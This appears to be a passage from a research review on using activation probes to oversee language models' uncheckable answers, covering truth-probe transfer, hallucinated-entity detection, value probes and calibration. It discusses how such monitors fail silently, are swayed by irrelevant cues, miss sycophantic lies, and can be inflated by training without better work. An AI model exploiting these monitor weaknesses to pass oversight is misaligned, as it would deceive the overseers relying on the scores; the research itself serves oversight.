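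Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each concept included several kinds of example, and instruction-following had six, including unjustified refusals and answers that contradict a document the user supplied. Probes for the first two concepts came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples, while those for instruction-following needed several hundred.

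The probe's improvement depended on which kinds of examples its training data covered. When Checkervarty trained a probe on examples of one kind and tested it on the same kind, about ten examples gave half of the possible improvement, whatever the concept. When he left out all examples of the kind he was testing, the remaining kinds still gave 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations, but only about two thirds for instruction-following. With real conversations in place of generated ones, the instruction-following figure fell to 51%.

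This last measurement is the one that matters for uncheckable answers, because training examples of the target kind are always missing. Whether truth more closely resembles "high-stakes" or "follows instructions" in this respect probably depends on how the training set is built. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets. Training on three datasets at once, with the target dataset left out, raised the AUROC of one 7-billion-parameter model by 42 percentage points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions. Training on varied datasets can therefore make up for much of the missing data. However, all of these target sets had known answers, and nobody yet knows whether a probe trained on a mixture of checkable datasets would work on questions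 of research judgement.

### Where transfer breaks down

A probe can fail because the model itself loses track of what is true when the wording is unfamiliar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models by changing how statements were written but not what they meant. They added typos and stray punctuation, put sentences in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

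For Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original text. Across model families and datasets, the AUROC fell as the perplexity of altered versions rose. Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on the altered text each time, so the AUROC fell because the information became harder to read, not because the probes had learned the wrong thing from the original text. On exam questions, the decline was slightly steeper for those the model answered correctly in their usual form than for the full set.

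How much this threatens oversight depends on what uncheckable answers look like. A model's own research proposal will be fluent and free of typos, and the model may assign a fairly high probability to every sentence in it. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are artificial. They also found that topics with higher initial perplexity were not always more fragile. Their result applies most clearly to odd wording, and less certainly to new ideas in ordinary prose.

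The study also suggests that larger models may not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, lost the most as text became less familiar, although Bao and colleagues found larger Llama models more consistent across negation. These findings can both be right because the two studies measured different things.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones can also change with difficulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) kept the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement. Some statements needed one fact ("The city of Paris is in France"). Others listed several cities and said how many were in a certain country. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did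 contain the answer, but the first probe used the wrong direction. Probes trained on sums with two operations also had AUROCs below 0.65 on sums with three.

This is the most direct evidence against easy-to-hard transfer, because the harder statements used no new facts. It is limited because the four models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, longer lists also made the sentences longer, and the probes read a single token of a statement that the model could not first work through in writing.

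Poulis and colleagues also found that performance on the easy set could not be used to predict which probes would fail. Probes trained on simple statements at an early layer were almost perfect on statements of that form. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC near 0, because they were partly detecting negation. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement, but someone with labels only for the simple ones would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

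Other cues come from how people collect the data, since correct answers may tend to be shorter, for example. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such cues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. This design is balanced because every answer appears with both words, so its length or style alone cannot predict the label. In Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA fell from an AUROC of 0.77 on new TriviaQA questions to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. The balanced probe fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Across three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, the balanced probes transferred better in five of six tests, but their AUROCs on unseen datasets were only 0.57 to 0.74. The two kinds of probe also read activations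 at different tokens, so the balancing may not explain all of the difference.

A probe's low score on a hard dataset is difficult to interpret by itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing the score with a floor, set by how well simple features of the input can predict the answer, and a ceiling, set by the best prediction possible from the full input. In one experiment, a small model had to infer how much a set of scientific studies disagreed. A change in the data lowered the probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, and the score remained about 80% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

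The same idea applies to the lists of cities, with chance (0.5) as the floor and the directly trained probe (0.82) as a rough ceiling. The transferred probe scored 0.57, so it recovered (0.57 − 0.5)/(0.82 − 0.5), or about 22%, of the gap between them. This distinguishes a bad probe from a hard task, but finding the ceiling requires labels on the hard examples.

Some transfers fail because the examples involve a different sort of falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but did not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on lies in a setting that reversed the usual expectation of honesty had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every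 one. The directions for ordinary truth and sycophantic lying were closer together in models without chat training, so chat training seems to have moved them apart. A probe that transferred well before chat training would need testing again afterwards.

### A stress test of both approaches

Most of these experiments used fairly clean datasets. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, made the data more like what a developer would face without labels. Their tasks contained a prominent feature other than truth, training sets made up almost entirely of one class, or questions with no factual answer. They used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared these methods:

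| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The model's probabilities for answers such as "True" and "False" |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own earlier guesses, given as examples in the prompt |
| CCS | Unlabeled pairs from the hard task |
| Principal component analysis | The direction along which those pairs differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labeled comparisons of two numbers |
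| Combined probe | The CCS loss on the hard task plus the labeled comparisons |
| Ensembles | Many random probes or principal components, weighted by their agreement with one another or their performance on the comparisons |

For reference, they also ran random baselines and trained probes with the true labels.

The test of prominent features used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt gave the 8B model a correct and an incorrect solution and asked it to identify the correct one. One version added that a professor had given a particular answer, picked at random from the two solutions, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, adding punctuation to a random solution changed accuracy by no more than 5 points, and rewriting it in another tense by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more prominent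 in the activations. Of the three features, it is the most worrying for oversight, because a respected person's opinion is close to what a human simulator would report.

Naturally occurring features caused similar problems. When the prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) had proposed remedying this in CCS by clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the professor's answers, and it made no appreciable difference.

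Unbalanced training sets should be a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the set is correct, every text ending in "Yes" is true, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the signal of truth along with the signal of the word. CCS did get worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. By the same reasoning, it should also have got worse when they were all incorrect, but it did as well as usual or better.

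A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran mock malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on labeled number comparisons instead of these sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70B model. With the 8B model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when given a balanced set.

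The 0.87 figure calls for some caution because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe could not have learned this cue from number comparisons, but the direction it found may still respond to signs of which model wrote the commands. The contrast between 0.87 and 0.67 also comes from just two models on one task, which is too little to establish that transfer improves with scale.

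The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation within the mathematics:

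relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

Here G is the set of mathematics scores and X is an equal mixture of mathematics and political scores. The measure is near 1 if the political scores cluster in the middle and 0.5 if the two sets have identical distributions. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with AUROCs above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two sets have the same average, a value below 0.6 means the variance of the political scores is more than two thirds that of the mathematics scores. The methods' scores were about as confident on the political questions, which have no factual answer, as on the mathematics questions.

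*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that the methods failed for different reasons. Some unsupervised methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct. An overseer who used such scores on research proposals could mistake a matter of taste for a confident finding.

Canavan and colleagues gave the methods help that a developer would lack. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics, and for the unsupervised probes they picked whichever orientation gave the higher AUROC. But they trained the probes on a single, very narrow dataset of number comparisons. The work on coverage suggests a broader set would transfer better, although adding more datasets of simple statements did not help much in preliminary tests on GSM8K. They also did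 not test methods that retrain the whole model.

### Testing a probe when there are no labels

In all of these studies, the researchers discovered the failures because they had the right answers. A developer using the same probe on uncheckable answers would have had only its scores, which looked as confident for political claims as for arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failure, in which an inadequate method may show no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically.

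Some checks on a probe don't require labels. A developer can change something that should not matter, such as which answer a professor endorses, and see whether the score moves. If it does, the score depends on something besides correctness. Another check compares several probes that do equally well on checkable answers. If two of them disagree on 30% of a set of yes-or-no claims, one of them is wrong on each disputed claim, so at least one probe is wrong on 15% or more of the set. Passing both checks doesn't prove that a probe works, because probes trained on the same labels can share a mistake and a developer can only vary the irrelevant details they think of.

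The developer can get stronger evidence by training the probe on easy claims, testing it on claims that took experts weeks to settle, and measuring how quickly performance declines. Such hard cases are scarce, so the results will be imprecise. If a probe is right about 70 claims out of 100, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. The decline also may not be smooth. Poulis and colleagues found that even probes trained on the counting statements began to do worse once the lists reached three cities, which results on one or two cities would not have revealed. Checkable cases may also differ from uncheckable ones in ways that matter, since a question that experts can settle usually has a definite answer.

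The held-out cases should therefore differ in kind as well as in difficulty. In a test suggested by Checkervarty's procedure, the developer sorts the checkable examples into kinds, such as historical claims, proofs, forecasts and experimental results, then leaves out each kind in turn, training the probe on the rest and testing it on the one left out. If performance drops sharply on any of them, there is little reason to trust the probe on a kind that nobody can check. Good performance on all of them strengthens the case for trusting it, though the uncheckable kind may still be an exception.

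Some answers become checkable later, such as when someone proves a conjecture, a forecast comes due, or a team carries out a research proposal. Developers can record the probe's scores now and compare them with the outcomes. To keep the test fair, they have to store the activations or the exact model, because a later version may have been trained on reports of the result. If a laboratory funds only the proposals that the probe scores highly, it will never learn how many good ones the probe scored low, so it would also need to fund a few low-scoring proposals at random. By the time the results arrive, the laboratory will probably be using a newer model with a newly trained probe. The old scores would then be evidence about its method for building probes, and it would still have to assume that the method works as well on the new model.

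## Reading a long answer: single claims and whole lines of reasoning

Most of the transfer experiments gave a probe one short statement or answer at a time. A biography of sixty claims is harder to score as a whole. Even if 95% of claims were right, an experimenter who labeled whole biographies would mark nearly all of them "wrong", and the label would not show which three or so claims were wrong. Grading each biography by its share of correct claims would give the probe more information, but would still not locate the errors. Short errors also get little weight when activations are averaged over the whole text. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a false date five tokens long gets only 0.5% of the weight.

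A single score for a whole answer also doesn't show an overseer which claims to look up. In training, a low reward for the whole answer discourages its true claims along with its false ones. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which scores individual facts without using activations, reports that fact-level scores lead to better corrections.

One solution is to score each claim separately. Another is to estimate partway through whether the reasoning is likely to reach a correct result. This suits proofs and long calculations, where a step matters mainly because of where it leads.

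### Labeling the parts of an answer

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find hallucinated entities, meaning names, dates, places, quantities and citations that a model has made up or got wrong. They started with LongFact, 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and added LongFact++, a set about ten times as large. The new questions cover 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, as well as famous people, research literature and landmark US court cases. The prompts asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gave the models many chances to make mistakes.

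Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, checked them with web search and marked each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true fact that the search failed to confirm got the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to recognise obscure facts.

The labels apply to entities rather than claims because a checker usually has to rewrite a claim before looking it up. To check "She moved there in 1931", the checker must replace "she" and "there" with a name and a place, and the rewritten sentence no longer matches the tokens the model produced. The entity "1931" appears word for word in the answer, so each of its tokens can take the entity's label.

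A person who independently checked 50 of the labels agreed with 42 of them, or 84%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In a larger test, the team had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. Claude caught 729 of them, or 81%, and missed the rest because it never selected them for checking. It also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities it checked. These errors limit any probe's measured performance on this data, because a probe that correctly classifies an entity as true is marked wrong if Claude flagged it.

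### From token scores to entity scores

The basic probe is linear. It takes each token's activation at a layer 95% of the way through the model and computes a probability pᵢ that token i belongs to a hallucinated entity.

Training on each token separately causes a problem. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong, but every token has the label "hallucinated". The words "born in" look the same before a correct year, so the probe cannot flag them here without also flagging them where they are harmless. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

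L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and y is 1 for "hallucinated" and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers every token in the answer, with a weight aᵢ of 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest. The second sum covers the entities s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

Suppose the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. These are the two losses, leaving out the weights:

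| True label | Loss over all tokens | Loss on the highest token |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The second loss is small for a wrong date if at least one token scores high, and for a right date only if every token scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe gets feedback on every token at first and later learns to rely on the tokens where the error shows.

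In testing, an entity's score is again the maximum over its tokens. This catches errors confined to one token but makes false alarms more likely for longer entities. If each token of a correct entity independently had a 2% chance of scoring too high, a five-token entity would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 13-token entity about 23%. In one set of answers, the median entity was five tokens long, and a tenth of the entities had about 13 or more. Combining entity scores into a probability for the whole answer is a separate problem.

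### How well the probes find false details

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty: per-token perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. To measure semantic entropy, they sampled ten continuations, grouped those that meant the same thing and measured how evenly the continuations were spread across the groups. They also trained LoRA probes, which add small trainable adjustments to the language model's own layers.

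The table gives AUROCs for the two main models. The probes' training data included no questions from HealthBench (medicine) or MATH (mathematics).

| Test set | Llama model | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
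| | 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| | 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| | 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Even the linear probes did much better than the uncertainty measures on long answers, whereas entropy beat the linear probe on short answers for the smaller model. One likely reason for the difference is that a model listing someone's awards may have several real ones to choose from, so it can be uncertain what to write next without being wrong. Three other models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B, gave similar results on LongFact, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 for linear probes and 0.87 to 0.89 for LoRA probes. Asking the two Llama models whether a sentence of theirs contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia (0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long answers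 (0.58 to 0.68).

The LoRA probe for the 70B model found 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the correct ones. In a biography with 60 entities, 6 of them hallucinated, it would flag about ten, and four of those would be real errors, compared with one if ten entities were picked at random. That is useful for guiding a fact-checker, but too unreliable for automatic decisions. When Obeso and colleagues made the 70B model abandon any answer in which a token scored above 0.5, its wrong answers to a set of hard factual questions fell from about 55 per 100 questions to 9, but its correct answers also fell, from 21 to 10.

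The study also tested a form of easy-to-hard transfer. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, regardless of how many short examples they were trained on. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the gap was less than 0.05. Labels on short answers therefore could not fully replace labels on long ones, even though both kinds of answer were checkable.

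A probe did not need the activations of the model that wrote the answer. LoRA probes' AUROC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on their own model's text. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) also found that an outside model, sometimes a smaller one, could match or beat the model that wrote the text at detecting where errors began. The probes therefore seem to depend more on what another model can detect in the text than on information only the writing model has. Developers could use a separate, trusted model to read the answers, but its knowledge would limit what the probe could catch. Obeso and colleagues' probes all did worse on text from larger models, which is the kind of text overseers of highly capable systems would need to check.

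A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the tokens where errors start. Gupta and Buscaldi's most precise detector for the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 had an AUROC of about 0.90 for the first token of an error. Only 2.4% of tokens began an error, and the detector found 23% of those. Of the tokens it flagged, 54% did begin an error.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe adds up evidence from the entries of an activation. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can also respond to combinations, such as two signals that indicate an error only when they occur together. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) compared the two on the LongFact labels and related data. They report that the MLP raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, but lowered it slightly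 on HealthBench.

However, their AUROC and accuracy figures for each probe are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. If the reported AUROCs are actually accuracies, they are not very informative, because most tokens are correct and a probe that never flagged anything would also score highly. On the augmented version of LongFact, the MLP detected only 8% of hallucinated tokens at its chosen threshold, while the linear probe detected 58%, although the MLP's reported AUROC was higher.

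Recall at a 10% false-alarm rate is more informative. The MLP raised it over the linear probe by only 1 to 3 percentage points on the three sets of long answers, but from 17% to 69% on TriviaQA. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached 76% on TriviaQA, though they scored whole entities and trained partly on trivia. The 17% may therefore reflect how Liang and Wang trained and scored their linear probe more than how well linear probes work in general.

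### Errors that claim scores miss

Consider this invented paragraph from a model's answer about an invented town:

> Aldermere closed its High Street to cars in May 2019, as the engineer Tomas Verhelst had recommended in a 2016 study. Over the following year, sales in the street's shops rose by 8%. Three shopkeepers wrote to the council to praise the change. The closure therefore brought the town more trade.

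Suppose Verhelst and his study do not exist, but the date, the sales figure and the three letters are real. Sales in neighbouring towns that kept their streets open rose by 11%, and forty other shopkeepers wrote to complain.

| Problem | Where it lies | What an entity probe can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "a 2016 study by the engineer Tomas Verhelst" | Flag the name or date |
| Omission | The 11% rise elsewhere | Nothing, as there is no token to score |
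| Misleading emphasis | The three letters of praise | Nothing, as the detail is true |
| False conclusion | "therefore brought the town more trade" | Usually nothing, as there is no false entity |

If the model deletes the invented study, every remaining entity is correct, but the paragraph is just as misleading and probably more convincing. A reward based only on entity scores would also fail to detect this.

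Relational errors, which connect real things in a false way, fall between these cases. For example, Verhelst might exist and have written a study that advised against the closure. Claude sometimes labeled a longer phrase for errors like this, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", so the probes may catch some of them. Scoring whole sentences would also cover the conclusion about Aldermere, but the labels would be harder to get. A web search would confirm that sales rose, but the annotator would also have to think of comparing them with sales elsewhere.

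The order of true claims can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark made from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model rewrote the summaries so that each claim stayed correct but the overall story was false. Scoring each claim separately cannot detect the false story.

A probe might still detect some misleading conclusions if the model contains the information that its answer omits. *D-Score* (2026) uses a hypothetical ideal probe, with access to everything a model computes, to separate false claims that the model's internal state could reveal from those it lacks the information to identify as false. If the model contains information about the 11% rise, its activations at "therefore" might contain some trace of it. A probe could learn to detect that trace only if someone labeled enough misleading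 conclusions, and a model without that information would have no such trace.

These gaps matter more for research proposals than for biographies. A proposal usually fails because it lacks a control experiment, overlooks another explanation or would not show what it is meant to show, so it can be worthless even if it contains no false entities.

### Estimating whether reasoning will succeed

The MATH results hint that probes can also say something about reasoning. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and probes trained on factual entities still predicted whether the final answer was wrong. Other researchers have looked for such a signal directly, using the idea of value from reinforcement learning:

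V(s) = E[r | s]

Here s is the question and the text so far, and r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The value is the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from s. If a model completes the same half-written solution ten times and seven of the answers are correct, the value is about 0.7.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small nonlinear probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe's average AUROC was 0.67 over four models and two test sets, one in mathematics and one in school science. A linear probe on the whole activation averaged 0.60, and asking the model for its confidence averaged 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one model it predicted correctness better than the probe on both test sets. At the end of the answer, the probe's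 AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changed the chance of success. For training targets, they had the model finish its solution several times from each paragraph break and checked the results. If 3 of 10 endings are correct when started before a paragraph and 8 of 10 when started after it, the change is +0.5. They then used this probe to choose among four candidates for each next paragraph. Accuracy on mathematics problems averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the next-best method, which prompted the model to estimate how likely each candidate was to be correct. But the strongest rival differed between models, and the probe's leads over it were 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 percentage points.

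*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) uses a value probe in a reinforcement learning method called POISE. The probe supplies a baseline rather than the reward itself. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's average reward on a question, and the algorithm subtracts it from the actual reward to get the advantage. A correct answer has an advantage of only 0.1 on a question that the policy gets right 90% of the time, but 0.9 on one that it gets right 10% of the time. Other methods estimate the baseline by sampling many answers to each question or by training a second large model.

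POISE samples two answers to each question. A linear probe uses the policy's activations and token uncertainties for one answer to predict the baseline for the other. Without this swap, a probe that recognised correct answers would cancel most of the reward. It might predict 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, leaving advantages of 0.1 and −0.1. Training raised the policy's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 25.8% to 50.1% with the swap and to 40.7% without it.

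Choi and colleagues also trained policies on six kinds of task, including code, science and logic puzzles, and a program marked every answer. On 17 benchmarks, POISE averaged 58.1% with Qwen3 4B and 49.9% with OLMo 3 7B, compared with 56.8% and 48.0% for DAPO, a leading method that used eight answers per question. The probe stayed accurate throughout training because the algorithm kept updating it with new marks. This is encouraging for live probes, but the policy could not increase its reward by fooling this one, since a program still decided the reward. The probe also learned how hard each question was for the policy, not whether a particular answer was right, so it would be little help in choosing the better of two proposals for the same prompt.

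### A general sense of being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal that would work across tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player has discovered the rule, its next paragraph satisfies the rule at a particular token. The researchers fed these conversations to Qwen3 8B and subtracted its average activations before that token from its average activations after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

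The axis separated tokens before success from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95 for rules not used to build it. Some of this separation could come from position, since tokens after success always come later in the paragraph. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include quirks of the game.

They then had Qwen answer 455 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asked it whether each answer was correct. The axis distinguished confident from unconfident replies with an AUROC above 0.75, and the model's score on the axis fell when it stopped to correct itself. These tests compared the axis with the model's stated confidence and behaviour, not with whether its answers were right.

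In the tests on code, working solutions tended to score higher than versions with bugs, but the axis separated working solutions more clearly from versions with single-letter variable names. Renaming variables consistently does not stop a program from working, so the axis apparently responds to how orderly code looks as well as to whether it is correct.

### Changing the representation

Jiang and colleagues also added the value direction to the model's activations. When they pushed towards high value, Qwen was more likely to say its answer was correct, backtracked less often and explained its code more briefly. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects. The model therefore seems to use this information as well as encode it. The result also gives overseers a reason to be cautious about high scores, because a model can score high when it has stopped checking its work.

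Training can raise the score without improving the work. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest value in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When told to use their preferred word in variable names, these models wrote code with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident about the task.

Xu and colleagues intervened more drastically, by setting activation entries to zero in one layer at a time. They chose the 1% most important to their value probe, which had worked with less than 1% of the entries. This reduced accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while zeroing random entries reduced it only to 74.6%. Factual recall, which they tested in one layer, changed little. These entries are evidently necessary for mathematics, but this doesn't show that the model uses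 them to estimate its chance of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen entries may overlap with unusually large ones, whose removal could disrupt many computations.

### Tasks without a checker

In all three studies, the training signal came from tasks with a definite test of success. Xu and colleagues used tasks with known answers, Choi and colleagues used programs to mark each answer, and in the guessing game a program or Claude checked whether each paragraph satisfied the rule. Nobody can supply r for a research proposal, because it has no such test.

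Human ratings could take its place, but the probe would then estimate the chance of a good rating. It would share the human simulator's weakness of rewarding reasoning that leads to a proposal people like. Rating would also be slow. Completing a proposal ten times from each of 20 paragraph breaks produces 200 proposals, which would take a researcher more than 33 hours to rate at ten minutes each. A judge could rate them quickly, but the probe would then learn to predict the judge. Choi and colleagues say it remains open whether a probe can predict even a baseline for tasks scored by judges or rubrics.

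The alternative is to train on checkable tasks and hope that the model represents "on the right track" the same way in research. The value axis makes this more plausible, since a direction found in a word game also tracked confidence in mathematics. But what the model treats as success on an uncheckable task must come from its training, and the experiment with preferred words suggests that rewarded habits can raise the score on the axis. A useful first test would be to compare these scores with the known answers to the AIME questions, especially those the model confidently got wrong. If the wrong answers scored as high as the correct ones, the axis would do little to catch a confident mistake in a research proposal.

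## Turning probe scores into probabilities, and what they add to asking the model

An overseer can use probe scores to rank claims for checking without knowing what a score of 0.9 means, but needs to know that when deciding whether to rely on a claim nobody will check. Even then, the score is useful only if the overseer couldn't get the same information more easily by asking the model or a judge.

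### Calibration and ranking

A probe is calibrated if, for every score s,

Pr(the claim is right | score = s) = s.

Of all the claims that get 0.8, 80% should be right. Few claims in a test set share exactly the same score, so researchers sort scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, acc(b) is the share of the bin's claims that are right, and conf(b) is their average score.

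Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to 60 claims, of which 45 are right, and 0.6 to 40 claims, of which 12 are right. To be calibrated, it should have given the first group 0.75 and the second 0.30. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.30, and weighting them by each group's share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.21. Replacing the two scores with 0.75 and 0.30 would reduce the ECE on these claims to 0 and leave their order unchanged. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, giving every claim the overall share that are right, here 0.57, would also reduce the ECE to 0. However, a single score for every claim would not help anyone choose between them.

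| Scores given | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.246 |
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.197 |
| 0.57 for every claim | 0.50 | 0 | 0.245 |

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between a claim's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Brier score as calibration error, minus the probe's ability to separate right claims from wrong ones, plus the unpredictability of the task. For the first probe, this is 0.0495 − 0.0486 + 0.2451 = 0.246. The calibration error is slightly larger than the separation term, so by this measure the probe does no better than the constant.

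Confidence figures from real models can have the same fault. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the confidence attached to each claim in a set of biographies had an AUROC of 0.88, yet the average confidence in the false claims was 0.83. Only five claims were false, too few for a precise estimate.

A low ECE can also mislead. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that ECE depends on the width of the bins. A probe that is overconfident about history and equally underconfident about sport can have an ECE of zero on a mixture of the two. Wrong labels also distort ECE, because a probe that gives a correct claim a high score looks overconfident if the claim is mislabeled as false. An ECE of 0.02 measured against labels as noisy as those of Obeso and colleagues would mostly show that the probe agrees with the labeler.

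### When errors become more common

Suppose a developer calibrates a probe on biographies in which 10% of claims are wrong, so that its score is the chance that a claim is *wrong*. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. If 18 wrong claims and 18 right ones score 0.5, that score is accurate, because half of the claims that receive it are wrong. In this example, 18% of the wrong claims and 2% of the right ones receive this score.

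The developer then uses the probe on obscure subjects, where 40% of claims are wrong. Suppose 18% of wrong claims and 2% of right ones still score 0.5. Among 1,000 new claims, 72 wrong ones and 12 right ones would then get that score, so the chance that a claim scoring 0.5 is wrong is now 72/84, or about 0.86.

In general, with an old error rate of π and a new one of π′,

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

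In the example, the old odds are 1 and the correction is (0.4/0.6)/(0.1/0.9) = 6, so the new odds are 6 to 1. For a linear probe, this is the same as adding log 6, about 1.79, to the constant b. The weights and the AUROC stay the same, so a test of ranking would not reveal the problem.

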